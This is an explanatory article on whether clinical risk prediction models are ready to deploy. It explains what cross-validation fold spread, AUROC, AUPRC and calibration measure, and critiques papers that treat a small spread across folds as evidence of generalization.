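# Judging whether a clinical risk model is reliable enough to deploy: cross-validation spread, AUROC, AUPRC and calibration

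## How a small spread across folds is used to argue that a model is ready

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has, or will develop, a particular condition. The data may be a few entries on a form, such as age and blood pressure, or an X-ray. The condition may be undiagnosed diabetes, sepsis in the next few hours, or disability three months after a stroke. Doctors use the probability to decide whom to test or treat, so before a hospital adopts a model, someone has to judge whether its probabilities are reliable enough for those decisions.

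Developers usually offer a short statistical report as evidence that a model is ready. The main result is something like "AUROC 0.90 ± 0.01 over five folds", often accompanied by the AUPRC and a calibration plot. Many developers conclude from this that the model is stable and will work on new patients. For example, *Response prediction of radiotherapy in lung cancer patients using multimodal data* reports calibration, stability across folds and resistance to overfitting (fitting quirks specific to one dataset instead of patterns that hold in other data) to validate the model's "reliability". Whether the conclusion follows depends on what each of these quantities measures.

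### The terms, worked through on six patients

A model tested on the same patients it was trained on will look better than it is. Five-fold cross-validation avoids this by dividing the dataset into five equal parts, called folds. The developers train a model on four folds, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set once. This produces five scores. The number before the ± is their mean, and the number after it is usually their standard deviation, here called the fold spread.

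Cross-validation is a form of internal validation, which means testing on patients from the same source as the development data. Testing once on a random fifth of the records, set aside beforehand, is also internal validation. External validation tests the model on patients from another place, period or kind of care.

The scores measure discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the event (the outcome the model predicts) above patients who do not. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed event rates. For example, about twenty of a hundred patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent should have the event. Six invented patients are enough to compute the main quantities by hand.

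| Patient | Predicted risk | Had the event? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | yes |
| B | 0.60 | no |
| C | 0.50 | yes |
| D | 0.30 | no |
| E | 0.20 | no |
| F | 0.10 | no |

A and C are the cases, and B, D, E and F are the controls. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in many papers) equals the probability that a random case gets a higher predicted risk than a random control. Two cases and four controls make eight pairs. A outranks all four controls, and C outranks all but B. The model therefore ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 7/8, or 0.875. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

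Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the event. It depends on a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which clinicians would act. At a threshold of 0.45, the model flags A, B and C, two of whom are cases, so precision is 0.67 and recall (the share of cases that the model flags, also called sensitivity) is 1. At a threshold of 0.70, the model flags only A, so precision rises to 1 and recall drops to 0.5. The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Here precision is 1 at the threshold that flags the first case and 0.67 at the threshold that adds the second, for an average of 0.83.

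A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, the share of patients who have the event, which is one third in this example. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence. *BCMM*, a paper on predicting how breast tumors respond to treatment, reports an AUPRC of 0.895, which is a real improvement on chance, although a random ranking would already score 0.72 on that dataset.

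As for calibration, the six predicted risks add up to 2.5 expected events, and two occurred. Halving every risk in the table would keep the ranking the same, so AUROC and AUPRC would not change, but the risks would then add up to 1.25 expected events, compared with the two that occurred.

In real data, too, a model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Ji, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal data fusion of dual-modal DWI-ADC MRI and clinical variables*, compared four models that predict disability or death 90 days after a stroke. Their new model, which combined brain scans with clinical data, had the highest AUROC on the held-out patients, 0.951. An older clinical model had an AUROC of 0.946 but a better Brier score, 0.077 against 0.094. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, so lower is better. The new model's predicted risks were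 too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. The test set had 85 patients, 18 of whom had a poor outcome, so none of these differences is firm, but the AUROCs alone would not have revealed a possible calibration problem.

Many readers do see only the AUROC. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which appraises models for appendicitis in children, cites a systematic review in which 90 percent of prediction studies relied on the area under the curve and 79 percent did not address calibration. A report that includes a calibration check is already better than most. A high AUROC also helps get a paper accepted, or authors behave as if it did. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) collected 306,888 AUC values from PubMed abstracts. They found too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and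 0.9 and too few just below, and concluded that some authors had pushed their results above these thresholds.

### The argument in print

One diabetes study is unusually explicit in arguing from a small spread to readiness. Netayawijit, Chansanam and Sorn-In (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction*, took 1,500 records from a public dataset of 100,000 on Kaggle, a website for sharing data and practicing modeling. About 35 percent of the 1,500 had diabetes. Their best model was a random forest, which pools the output of many decision trees. Its AUROCs in the five folds were 0.997, 0.999, 0.998, 0.998 and 0.998, which they summarize as 0.998 ± 0.001.

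In their results section, they write that this low variance suggests minimal overfitting and supports "the model's reliability in real-world clinical settings". They label each fold "Excellent" or "Outstanding" and say these labels reinforce the model's "suitability for deployment in high-stakes predictive tasks". They contradict this in the abstract, where they correctly state that the results "should not be interpreted as clinical performance" and that deployment must not be considered before external, prospective validation.

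The five scores cannot show whether the model is ready, because it is unclear whether the data come from real patients. The abstract describes the Kaggle dataset as synthetic or derivative, while the methods section describes patients of several healthcare providers across Thailand. If the records are synthetic, an AUROC of 0.998 measures how well a random forest recovers a pattern in an artificial table, and it would be just as steady from fold to fold. The study also includes tests across years and across three institutions, but the authors simulated both, so each "institution" is close to being another fold of the same dataset. They concede that these are not true tests of generalization.

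A disclaimer in an abstract does not reliably keep a model from being used on patients, either. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two widely used Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, whose authenticity they could not verify. They found 125 studies that had used these datasets to build prediction models, and evidence that three of the models had reached clinical practice. The datasets scored 0 out of 9 on the essential provenance criteria, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university behind the work. Most of the studies recommended using their models on patients, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026). When the critics challenged one of the papers, an author cited 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal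 retracted that paper. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that such datasets are for benchmarking and development and are not primary evidence for medical decisions.

The inference from a small spread to readiness is also weak when the data come from real patients. In *A hybrid machine learning approach for automated malaria diagnosis*, Siddiqui, Bera and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on 15,938 microscope images of blood smears from an Indian research institute. They report a five-fold accuracy of 98.2 ± 0.2 percent and write that the low standard deviation "confirms the robustness and generalization ability" of their method. But the five fold accuracies they list, 98.2, 98.6, 98.4, 96.8 and 98.7, have a standard deviation of about 0.8, four times the published figure. A difference of 0.6 of a percentage point should not change anyone's view of the classifier, but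 it is odd that nobody rechecked a figure used to confirm generalization. All the images came from the one institute, and the researchers had no record of which ones belonged to the same patient.

Aljehani, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reading of Postoperative Cochlear Implant X-Rays*, used the spread to choose among models. They trained eight versions of a classifier to spot badly placed electrodes in X-rays from 673 patients. One version had a mean AUROC of 0.861 with a fold spread of 0.030, while the spreads for the other seven ranged from 0.061 to 0.129. They say this consistency suggests that the version "generalizes more reliably across different patient subsets" than more complex designs. But each fold held only 16 or 17 abnormal cases, and the percentage of them that this version caught varied widely across folds, with a mean of 57.7 percent and a spread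 of 22.8 points. Aljehani and colleagues insist on external validation before any clinical use, so they rely less on the small spread than the diabetes paper does.

Ji and colleagues obtained almost the same spread for their stroke model, 0.940 ± 0.031 over five folds, but drew a much weaker conclusion. They call the result a supplementary check on robustness and say that it "does not replace external validation".

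There is also no agreed standard for what counts as a small spread. *Classification of cystoid macular edema status from retinal vasculitis fluorescein angiography images* reports a mean AUROC of 0.777 ± 0.132 over five folds, with single folds between 0.637 and 0.984, and recommends cautious interpretation. In *Development and validation of a cytokine-driven predictive model for COVID-19 severity*, the AUROCs of ten folds range from 0.657 to 1.00. Their standard deviation works out at about 0.13, practically the same figure, but the paper describes "minor fluctuations". *Ensemble machine learning for predicting renal function decline in chronic kidney disease* reports an AUROC of 0.87 ± 0.02 over repeated runs and a calibration slope of 0.96 (the ideal is 1), and infers that the model is "suitable for a wide range of clinical applications". That study also includes an external validation,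 which would have been a better basis for the claim.

### Four claims in one number

Part of the problem is that words like "stable", "robust" and "reliable" have no fixed meaning in these papers. The confusion can start before there are any results. The methods section of *Construction of a depression risk prediction model for hepatitis B patients*, a study of 189 people, lists the standard deviation of the AUROC over five folds as a way to evaluate "the stability and generalization ability of the model". Stability and generalization ability are different properties, and papers use the figure after the ± sign to support at least four distinct claims.

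The most literal way to read ± 0.01 is as a margin of error, meaning that if the whole study were repeated on new patients from the same source, the AUROC would again be close to 0.90. This is a claim about the precision of the score, which is measured by the standard error, not by the spread across folds.

A different claim is that the same modeling procedure, applied to a somewhat different sample, will produce a model that performs about as well. Cross-validation comes closest to testing this claim, because it trains five models on five different, though heavily overlapping, selections of patients. The remark by Aljehani and colleagues about "different patient subsets" is fairly close to this claim. So is the diabetes paper's observation that performance held up across training and test splits, though the same sentence then moves on to real clinical settings.

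Clinicians and patients are likely to care more about a third thing, whether an individual's predicted risk is dependable, meaning that a patient given a 30 percent risk would still have been given 30 percent if the developers had trained the model on another sample. The six patients show why AUROC cannot measure this. Suppose a retrained model swaps the risks of the two cases, so that A gets 0.50 and C gets 0.80, and also swaps two controls, so that B gets 0.30 and D gets 0.60. It still ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly, precision at the 0.45 threshold is still two in three, and the risks still add up to 2.5. The two models are identical by every score computed above, but D, whose risk has doubled, now gets treatment, and B no longer does. The spread across folds can be zero however many such swaps occur, because it measures variation in a summary over patients, and the swaps leave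 that summary unchanged.

A decision to deploy depends on the last claim, that the model will work in other hospitals and in later years. The folds provide almost no evidence for this, since they all come from the same source. A hospital with a million records could estimate its own AUROC to the third decimal and learn very little about how the model would perform at the hospital across town, where laboratories, coding habits and patients differ. "Real-world clinical settings" in the diabetes paper and "generalization ability" in the malaria paper are both expressions of this claim, but the evidence for them mainly shows how the procedure behaves when its training sample changes.

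One of these claims can be false while another is true. A model trained on a very large dataset may have a precisely estimated score and a training procedure that is insensitive to the choice of training data, yet still perform poorly in other settings. A model from a small study may perform well in other settings even though its score has a wide margin of error.

### Why the argument persuades

This argument is popular largely because it takes little work. A developer with one dataset can run cross-validation with a few lines of code and some computing time, and report "0.90 ± 0.01" the same afternoon. External validation requires a second hospital with compatible records and usually months of negotiating data agreements. Reviewers have also come to expect the cross-validation result.

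Cross-validation is also better than the single held-out test it often replaces. When Aljehani and colleagues tested their eight classifiers on a single held-out set, the AUROCs averaged 0.069 higher than under cross-validation. The classifier that had appeared best fell from 0.932 to 0.835. A reader with only the single split would have believed the higher figure, and cross-validation required no new patients.

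A large spread across folds is a warning. If a score moves between 0.64 and 0.98 depending on which fifth of the patients serves as the test set, the mean is too uncertain to report to two decimals, let alone act on. The cause may be the amount of data more than the model. The study of macular edema had 117 patients, so each test fold held about 23, and the paper attributes the spread to the modest size of the cohort. Either way, the developers know that they need more patients before they can conclude much.

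A small spread across folds doesn't show that a model is reliable, only that one warning sign is absent. *Early vs late fusion of qMIDS with machine learning based classifiers*, a paper on diagnosing oral cancer from gene activity, makes a more defensible argument from small spreads. Its spreads were narrow compared with the improvements it reports, but it treats them as "supportive rather than definitive evidence against overfitting" and still calls for independent cohorts of patients recruited for the purpose.

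## What k-fold cross-validation does and which performance it estimates

In a dataset of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had the event, developers who set k, the number of folds, to five first assign every patient to one of the five folds. Random assignment gives each fold 20 events on average, but a single fold could easily get 14 or 26. Stratification removes this variation by shuffling the 100 cases and the 900 controls separately and dividing each group evenly among the folds, so that every fold gets exactly 20 cases and 180 controls. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, recommend stratification for any yes-or-no outcome and consider it necessary when events are rare. With rare events, a randomly assigned fold may contain no cases, and its AUROC then cannot be computed.

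The developers set fold 1 aside, train a model on the other 800 patients (80 events), and use it to predict the risks of the 200 patients in fold 1. They compute an AUROC from those predictions, then repeat the process for each of the other four folds. Training here means every step that learns from the data, including filling in missing values and selecting predictors, so they have to redo all of it in each round. After five rounds, every patient has one predicted risk from a model trained without that patient's data, and the developers report the mean of the five AUROCs as their main result.

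After cross-validation, the developers run the same procedure on all 1,000 patients and deploy the resulting sixth model, not one of the first five. This model is untested, and nobody can test it fairly on this dataset because it was trained on every patient in it. Wilimitis and Walsh call it a fundamental misconception that cross-validation produces a model ready for use. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, write that students often ask which of the k models they should keep, and answer that they should keep none. Cross-validation tests a way of building models, so the AUROC reported for the deployed model is inferred from the results of the other five.

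### Three performances the score might estimate

A hospital wants to know how well its deployed model would perform on an unlimited number of new patients from the same source. Someone comparing two model-building methods wants to know the average performance of the models each method would produce from other samples of 1,000 patients. A third quantity is the average true performance of the five models trained during cross-validation, which depends on the patients in this dataset and how they were split into folds. These three quantities are usually close but not identical, and a single cross-validated score cannot estimate all of them equally well.

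Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved for linear regression fitted by least squares that the cross-validation score estimates the average performance of models fitted to other samples better than it estimates the performance of the deployed model. The proof assumes normally distributed noise with constant variance and uses squared error to measure performance.

The proof uses the fact that least squares divides the information in the outcomes into the fitted coefficients and the residuals (the gaps between observed and fitted outcomes). Under these assumptions, the two are statistically independent once the patients' predictor values are fixed. The deployed model's true error depends only on the coefficients, while the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals. For example, when each fold holds one patient, the error for a left-out patient is the ordinary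 residual divided by a number that comes from the predictors alone. The cross-validated error therefore does not show whether chance has pushed the coefficients unusually far from the truth and made this model worse than most.

Bates and colleagues also put the result as a thought experiment. Suppose a second dataset had the same patients with the same predictor values, but with outcomes drawn afresh. Cross-validating on the second dataset would be exactly as informative about the model fitted to the first as cross-validating on the first. When the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of patients, the expected squared gap between the cross-validated error (CV) and the deployed model's error is approximately

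(mean of CV − average error)² + variance of CV + variance of the deployed model's error.

The first two terms measure how well cross-validation estimates the average over samples. The third is the extra uncertainty about this particular model, which the cross-validated score does not reduce.

The score still has some use for judging the deployed model, because it estimates how good such models are in general and the deployed model is one of them. It doesn't show whether this model is better or worse than others built the same way. That may be why *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) reports the somewhat unexpected finding that ordinary cross-validation scores are still informative about one specific model. Its method uses repeated cross-validation to refine that model's result on a single held-out set.

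The importance of the distinction depends mostly on the number of predictors per patient. With few predictors and many patients, the differences between these errors are small compared with sampling error, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulation used 100 observations and 20 predictors. The distinction matters much less for a model with eight predictors and 1,000 patients than for a classifier built on hundreds of genes in 100 patients. The theorem also does not cover logistic regression, random forests or the AUROC, which most clinical papers use, although other researchers had already found that cross-validated error was only weakly related to actual error. The same result holds for bootstrap estimates and for a single split followed by a refit on all the data, so switching to either method does not avoid the problem.

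The average over the five fold models matters mainly to people who calculate confidence intervals. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, note that one published interval is valid for that average, while others are meant for the expected performance over new samples. The two quantities are equal only if the modeling procedure is stable enough. An interval for the five fold models, which nobody will use, may not be valid for the sixth model, which will be used.

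### Smaller training sets and the choice of k

Each of the five cross-validation models was trained on 800 patients, while the deployed model was trained on 1,000. If the procedure improves with more data, as most do, the cross-validated score slightly underestimates the deployed model's performance. The size of the underestimate depends on how much performance improves between 800 and 1,000 patients, which nobody knows in advance.

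A larger k shrinks this bias. Two folds leave 500 patients for training, ten folds leave 900, and leave-one-out cross-validation, where each patient is a separate fold, leaves 999. Wilimitis and Walsh measured the effect on records of intensive care patients by refitting the chosen model and testing it on 8,224 hospital visits kept out of the cross-validation. Repeated and nested cross-validation underestimated the model's AUROC by about 1 to 2 percent and its AUPRC by 5 to 9 percent, and the gap was widest with few folds.

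O'Connell and Speiser prove that, to a first approximation, the variance of the k-fold score does not depend on k. For scores that average over single patients, such as the Brier score, they conclude that leave-one-out generally has the smallest variance of any choice of k, provided that the procedure behaves normally as data accumulate. The usual argument against a large k is that the training sets then overlap almost completely, which makes the score more variable. Wilimitis and Walsh repeat this advice, but O'Connell and Speiser call it misleading.

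That conclusion does not apply to the AUROC, which compares pairs of patients. The 1,000 patients form 90,000 pairs of one case and one control, but ordinary k-fold cross-validation compares only patients in the same fold. Five folds use 18,000 of the pairs, ten folds use 9,000, and one patient per fold leaves none. The noise from randomly assigning patients to folds therefore grows with k, so five or ten folds remain a sensible compromise for the AUROC. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) also gives these as the usual values. It warns against choosing k based on the result it gives and says that repeating the procedure with fresh folds generally improves it.

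### Tuning on the folds that produce the score

In practice, developers try many ways of building the model rather than just one. They vary the algorithm, set of predictors and settings, and keep the combination with the best cross-validated score. Tsamardinos and colleagues call each combination a "configuration" and the search for the best one "tuning".

Reporting the winning configuration's score is a mistake because the configuration won partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high. Suppose that twenty configurations all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest estimate will then be about 0.837 on average. Real configurations are evaluated on the same patients, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. The inflation grows with the number of configurations and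 shrinks with the number of patients. In a study of real datasets, Tsamardinos and colleagues found that it was often between 5 and 10 percent of the AUROC in samples of fewer than 100. Smaller training sets bias the estimate downward, and nobody can tell beforehand which bias will be larger.

Choosing a model by its fold spread has the same weakness. In the cochlear implant study, the preferred version had the smallest spread of the eight versions. That figure is probably lower than the version's true spread, because it is the smallest of eight noisy estimates.

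Nested cross-validation repairs the score by treating tuning as part of training. With the 1,000 patients and twenty configurations, it works like this:

1. Set fold 1 aside. This is the outer test fold, and it plays no part in tuning.
2. Cross-validate all twenty configurations on the other four folds, training on three (600 patients) and testing on the fourth, in turn. This is the inner loop.
3. Train the winning configuration on all 800 patients and test it once on fold 1.
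4. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside, and average the five outer scores.

The five rounds may each select a different configuration, which is acceptable because the outer score estimates the performance of the whole procedure of tuning and then fitting. To get the model for deployment, the developers run the same tuning on all 1,000 patients and refit the best configuration. The whole process takes 506 model fits, compared with 101 for tuning without the outer loop. Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a correction that requires no additional model training. It resamples the held-out predictions of all the configurations, selects the best configuration in each resample and scores it on the patients left out of that resample.

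*Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* is a recent clinical example of nested cross-validation, with ten outer folds and five inner folds. The inner loop sets the penalty of a LASSO model, a regression that shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors and drops some of those predictors. Each patient's held-out risk estimate therefore comes from a model that was neither trained nor tuned on that patient.

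Published estimates of the inflation vary widely. *BIMS-GA*, a study that searches for a set of genes to diagnose pancreatic cancer, reports an AUROC of 0.942 on the full dataset. Repeating the whole search inside each outer fold gave an AUROC of 0.886 on the held-out predictions, and the paper attributes the difference of 0.056 to selection. The search was also unstable, as two of the outer folds recovered most of the final gene set and three recovered almost none of it.

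Wilimitis and Walsh found that leaving out the outer loop hardly inflated the AUROC. They tuned a logistic regression over a modest number of settings to predict death in hospital, using 41,121 visits, 4,320 of which ended in death. Nested cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.814, and the versions without an outer loop gave 0.818 to 0.821. They concluded that nested cross-validation was not worth the extra work for data like theirs, but they recommend it when there are many predictors relative to the number of patients or many configurations to try. Readers of a paper with 200 patients and a long list of algorithms should therefore check for an outer loop before trusting its AUROC.

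### A single split or the bootstrap instead

The simplest alternative is to train on a random 70 or 80 percent of the patients and test on the rest. Its one advantage is that developers who deploy the model without refitting it have tested the same model the hospital will use. But the model is trained on fewer patients, and in the running example an 80/20 split leaves only 20 events for testing. Collins and colleagues also note that developers who dislike the result can split again until they get a better one.

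Bootstrap optimism correction uses all the patients for both purposes. The developers fit the model to all 1,000 patients and compute its AUROC on the same patients. This is the apparent performance, which is too high. They then estimate how much too high:

1. Draw 1,000 patients from the dataset at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. About 632 different patients end up in this bootstrap sample.
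2. Build a new model on the bootstrap sample, repeating every modeling step.
3. Compute its AUROC on the bootstrap sample and again on the original 1,000 patients. The first minus the second is its optimism.
4. Repeat many times and average the optimism.

The corrected AUROC is the apparent AUROC minus the average optimism. If the apparent AUROC is 0.84 and the average optimism is 0.03, the developers report 0.81. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) credits the formula to the biostatistician Frank Harrell. Steyerberg and co-workers found that 200 bootstrap samples were enough to estimate the optimism precisely, but Collins, Harrell and colleagues recommend at least 500.

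Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, compared single splits, cross-validation and the bootstrap by cutting two large medical databases into small datasets. They fitted a logistic regression to each small dataset and used all the remaining patients to measure the model's true performance. Each small dataset had about 15 cases and 66 controls in the database on Down syndrome screening, and about 25 cases and 102 controls in the one on emergency cesarean deliveries. The median error in AUROC was larger for a single split than for the bootstrap, by 0.022 for Down syndrome and 0.012 for cesareans. Ten-fold cross-validation repeated twenty times did as well as the bootstrap, but a single run did worse. In simulations with five or fewer events per predictor, the bootstrap tended to overestimate AUROC and cross-validation tended to underestimate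 it.

Collins and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using data from a trauma trial of 20,207 patients. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients and used four real predictors and ten noise variables to model death within 28 days. In small samples the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model developed on the whole trial scored 0.815. Split-sample estimates were too low and varied widely, and bootstrap estimates were closest to the large-sample value. In very large samples all the methods agreed, so splitting had no advantage there either.

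Most of this evidence comes from regression models, and the bootstrap correction can fail badly for models that nearly memorize their training data. Suppose half of all patients have the outcome, and a model stores the outcome of every training patient and predicts at random for everyone else. Its true accuracy on new patients is 50 percent, but its apparent accuracy is 100 percent. When the model is refitted on a bootstrap sample, its accuracy on that sample is also 100 percent. On the original dataset, the refitted model is correct for the 63 percent of patients who were in the sample and for half of the others, or about 82 percent in total. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 points, which gives a corrected accuracy of 82 percent. Cross-validation would estimate about 50 percent, because it tests each model only on patients left out of its training set.

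The bootstrap is a good default for a regression on a modest dataset. Repeated cross-validation suits a wider range of models and is safer for flexible ones such as random forests. A single split makes sense when refitting takes too much computation, as with large neural networks, or when legal restrictions keep two databases apart. Collins and colleagues would accept a single split only if both parts are very large.

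### Averaging five AUROCs or pooling the predictions

There are two ways to get one AUROC from five folds. Averaging computes an AUROC in each fold and takes the mean. Pooling puts all 1,000 held-out predictions into one list and computes a single AUROC. According to *A strategy to build and validate a prognostic biomarker model*, the advantage of pooling is a smaller expected standard error. Pooling also works when folds are too small to compute an AUROC in each. Wilimitis and Walsh use "pooling" to mean averaging the folds' curves point by point, so readers may need to check which meaning a paper uses.

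The drawback is that in 72,000 of the 90,000 pairs in the pooled list, the two patients' risks come from different models. Suppose one model gives a case 0.6 and a control 0.4, and another, whose risks run lower, gives a case 0.3 and a control 0.1. Each model ranks its own pair correctly, so the averaged AUROC is 1. In the pooled list, the second case (0.3) falls below the first control (0.4), and the AUROC drops to 0.75. The deployed model will score every patient on one scale, so this drop is a poor guide to how well it will rank them. It does show that the fold models differ in the level of risk they predict, which the averaged AUROC does not reveal.

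With leave-one-out, the distortion is systematic. Removing a case from the dataset leaves 99 events among 999 patients, and removing a control leaves 100. A model that has learned nothing and predicts its training set's event rate therefore gives every case a slightly lower risk than every control, so its pooled AUROC is 0 instead of the 0.5 an uninformative model should get. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, proved that this link between the training set and the held-out patient exists in any dataset. On random data, logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients had an average AUROC of 0.23, while random forests, whose predictions were pulled less toward the average, got 0.48.

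The effect also appears in real data. In *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) predicted diabetes from sex and waist-hip ratio in 198 people, 29 of whom had it. Leave-one-out gave an AUROC of 0.54 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.468, which is worse than chance, for ridge regression, which pulls predicted risks toward the average. The other resampling methods gave the two models similar AUROCs. In the worst of their simulations, the pooled leave-one-out AUROC was 0.274 too low. Developers who use this score to tune the penalty will tend to choose one that is too weak, so the model overfits.

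Exact stratification removes this particular bias. In the running example, every training set has 80 events among 800 patients, so the event rate does not depend on which patients were held out. Predictions can still differ in scale between folds for other reasons, for instance if tuning picks a strong penalty in one fold and a weak one in another. These differences need not be large. The pancreatic cancer study reports a pooled AUROC of 0.886 and an averaged one of 0.894.

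Averaging is usually the better choice, but it needs enough cases in every fold. If a dataset of 100 patients has ten events, each of five stratified folds holds two, and each fold's AUROC depends on how those two patients rank. For small samples, Geroldinger and colleagues recommend leave-pair-out cross-validation, among other methods. It holds out one case and one control, trains on everyone else, and checks whether the case gets the higher predicted risk. Both predictions come from the same model, so differences in scale between models cannot affect the comparison. The method requires one fit per pair, or 900 fits for those 100 patients and 90,000 for the 1,000 in the running example.

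## What the standard deviation across folds measures

Suppose that five-fold stratified cross-validation on the 1,000 patients in the running example, 100 of whom had the event, gives a mean AUROC of 0.80. Each fold has 20 cases and 180 controls. Even if all five models had a true AUROC of exactly 0.80, their scores would differ because each model is tested on a different 20 cases. To interpret the spread across folds, a reader first needs to know how much spread chance alone would produce.

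### How far apart five scores should be

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a useful approximation in 1982. If a model with true AUROC A is tested on n1 cases and n0 controls, the variance of the measured AUROC is about

[A(1 − A) + (n1 − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n0 − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n1 · n0),

where Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A).

The denominator is the number of case-control pairs, here 3,600. These pairs are not independent because they share patients. A single case with an unusually low predicted risk ranks below many of the 180 controls at once. The terms containing Q1 and Q2 account for this sharing. Q1 is the probability that two random cases both outrank the same control, and Q2 is the probability that one case outranks two random controls. If the pairs were independent, these terms would drop out of the numerator and the standard deviation would be below 0.007. The result is approximate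 because the short expressions for Q1 and Q2 assume that predicted risks follow a particular kind of distribution.

With A = 0.80, Q1 is 0.667 and Q2 is 0.711. The three terms of the numerator are 0.16, 0.51 and 12.73. Dividing their sum by 3,600 gives a variance of 0.00372, or a standard deviation of 0.061. If a model is equally good in every fold, its AUROC should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.06 across folds.

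The last term makes up 95 percent of the numerator, and once divided by the number of pairs, it depends almost entirely on the number of cases. Ten times as many controls would lower the expected spread only from 0.061 to 0.060, while twice as many cases would lower it to 0.044. Using more folds raises the expected spread because each fold is smaller. With the same 1,000 patients and the same AUROC, it is 0.039 with two folds and 0.086 with ten. With 10,000 patients in five folds, it would be 0.019. The fold spread therefore mostly measures how many cases are in each fold and provides little information about the model.

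The formula is still in clinical use. *Rapid and Robust Identification of Sepsis Using SeptiCyte RAPID* lists it among the methods used to calculate its AUROC confidence intervals. The formula applies only to the AUROC, not to the AUPRC.

### When a spread is too small

Five scores are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², and s is their sample standard deviation, then 4s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. It has 4 because the five deviations from the mean add up to zero, so any four determine the fifth. Fold scores are only roughly independent and normal, but the result still gives a rough range for σ.

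A chi-square variable with 4 degrees of freedom falls between 0.48 and 11.14 in 95 percent of cases. If σ = 0.061, s therefore falls between 0.021 and 0.102 in 95 percent of cases. Two teams with equally good models and equally large datasets could easily report 0.80 ± 0.02 and 0.80 ± 0.10, and this difference would give the first team no reason to call its model more stable.

A spread of 0.01 or less requires a chi-square value of at most 4 × 0.0001/0.00372, or about 0.11, which has a probability of 0.0014, or about once in 700 cross-validations. A printed 0.01 may be a rounded 0.0149, and chance produces a spread that low about once in 150 cross-validations. Either way, "0.80 ± 0.01" from folds of 20 cases needs an explanation other than model stability, because even a perfectly stable model would have an expected spread of 0.061, which comes entirely from the test patients.

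Whether a small spread is plausible depends first on the number of cases per fold. At an AUROC of 0.80 and a prevalence of 10 percent, a spread of 0.01 is normal for folds with about 740 cases each, or roughly 37,000 patients across five folds. If the folds are much smaller, the figure after the ± may be a different statistic, such as the standard deviation over repeated runs of cross-validation. NumPy, the Python numerical library, divides by five instead of four by default, which makes a five-fold spread about a tenth smaller. Leakage, meaning information that the model would not have for a new patient, can also shrink the spread by pushing every fold toward a perfect score.

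Selection could also explain the small spread. The version the cochlear implant researchers preferred had the smallest spread of the eight versions, 0.030. For folds with as few cases as theirs, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an expected spread of about 0.06, and a spread of 0.030 or less would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The expected spread also shrinks as the AUROC approaches 1, because a model that ranks almost every pair correctly has little room to vary. These are the values for folds of 20 cases and 180 controls:

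| True AUROC | Expected fold spread | Usual range over five folds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.068 | 0.024 to 0.113 |
| 0.80 | 0.061 | 0.021 to 0.102 |
| 0.90 | 0.047 | 0.016 to 0.078 |
| 0.95 | 0.034 | 0.012 to 0.057 |
| 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.005 to 0.026 |

The normal approximation is poor in the bottom row, where scores pile up just below 1, but the trend is clear. When the AUROC is near-perfect, a tiny spread adds little information. In the diabetes study, which has 1,500 records and an AUROC of 0.998, chance alone would produce a spread of only about 0.003.

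### From the spread to a standard error

The standard deviation across folds measures how much the AUROC varies from one fold to another. The reported AUROC is the mean of five folds, so it varies less. If the folds were independent, the standard error of the mean would be the standard deviation divided by √5, or 0.061/√5 = 0.027. The Hanley–McNeil formula, applied to all 100 cases and 900 controls, also gives 0.027. The 95 percent confidence interval would then be about 0.75 to 0.85. Papers report either the standard deviation or the standard deviation divided by √k after the ± sign, often without specifying which, and with five folds the first is more than twice the second.

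Even if the folds were independent, the observed spread would give an unreliable standard error. The spread can easily fall anywhere between 0.02 and 0.10, so dividing it by √5 gives a standard error between 0.009 and 0.045. A formula that uses all the held-out patients gives a much steadier estimate. Hanley and McNeil's formula does this, as does the 1988 method of DeLong and co-workers, which makes no assumption about the distribution of risks. DeLong's method computes the share of controls with lower risks than each case and the share of cases with higher risks than each control, then calculates the standard error from the variation in those shares.

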